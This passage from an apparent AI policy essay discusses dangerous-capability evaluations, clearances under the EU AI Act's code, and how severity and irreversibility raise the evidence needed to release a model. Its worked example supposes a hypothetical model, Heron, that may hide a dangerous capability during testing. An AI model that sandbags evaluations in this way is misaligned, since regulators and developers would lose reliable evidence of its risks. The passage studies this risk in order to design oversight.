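The work on controls is the easiest to share. A government institute could test a set of controls once and let every developer use the results, provided the developers hired teams that worked in the same way. Elicitation may be manageable too. METR hoped a small, experienced team could do what its guidelines require in about a month, though it warned that the work was still labour-intensive.

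Small developers also rarely have the most capable models, so they can often compare their model with an existing one instead. McCaslin and colleagues accept this from developers that can't afford trials with human experts, but warn of "ratcheting", the same build-up of small increases that Wallace and colleagues described. To prevent this, a regulator could require developers to compare their models with a fixed model that has passed the full tests. Small companies following the EU code can write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

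The chairs of the group that drafted the code's safety chapter expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the AI Act's compute threshold within a few years, and asked the European Commission for a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption. That would spare the developers of weaker models most of the work. Small companies should get help with the costs but still have to meet the same standard of evidence, because a model that could help someone make a virus is just as dangerous when a small company builds it.

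### Is a clearance worth having if it soon expires?

A clearance that lasts six months is useful if it takes a month to renew, but it is out of date on arrival if it takes a year to obtain. The standard therefore can't require a laboratory trial for every model, though the occasional trials METR proposes could also supply controls for the quicker tests.

Renewal should also take less work than the first clearance. The developer already has the tasks, the teams and the control results, and the EU code doesn't require it to repeat parts of an assessment that are still appropriate. If only the tools have changed, the teams can concentrate on what the new tools make possible.

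The rule must also specify what happens when a clearance expires. The developer has a reason to start the new tests early if the presumption returns automatically, but a reason to delay if the model can stay on sale without safeguards until somebody finishes them.

### Severity and reversibility

Kaur's rule that worse harms require stronger evidence has large effects in practice. Keep everything about Heron the same, including the $10 million cost of safeguards and the 2% chance of hiding, but change the damage from a wrong release:

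| Damage | Probability of danger must be below | Expert teams that must fail |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 1 |
| $1 billion | 1% | 5 |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | No number is enough |

In the last row, the chance that Heron is hiding the capability is enough to keep the probability at about 0.5%. The developer should install the safeguards unless it can find much stronger evidence that Heron wouldn't hide it. For the most severe harms, this standard will therefore often leave the presumption in place, even though it allows rebuttal.

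Whether the developer can reverse the release matters as much. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody invents a method that would make Heron dangerous. If Heron stays on the developer's servers and the developer checks for new methods every month, attackers have at most a few weeks to use one. The chance that such a method appears within five years is 23%, and if the developer has published the weights by then, it can't withdraw the model. To publish them, it would need a larger margin, a forecast covering several years, and teams that, like OpenAI's with gpt-oss, trained the model as hard as a determined attacker would.

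A developer can also postpone publishing the weights, which is irreversible. The code lists this delay as one possible safeguard. Keeping the model on the developer's own servers for a year would give outsiders time to look for new methods, and would show whether the forecast made at release was roughly right. But ordinary users would be testing a version that refuses dangerous requests, so their failure to find anything dangerous would be weak evidence of what the model could do once somebody removed its refusals. The developer would have to give some independent experts access to the unrestricted version for that year.
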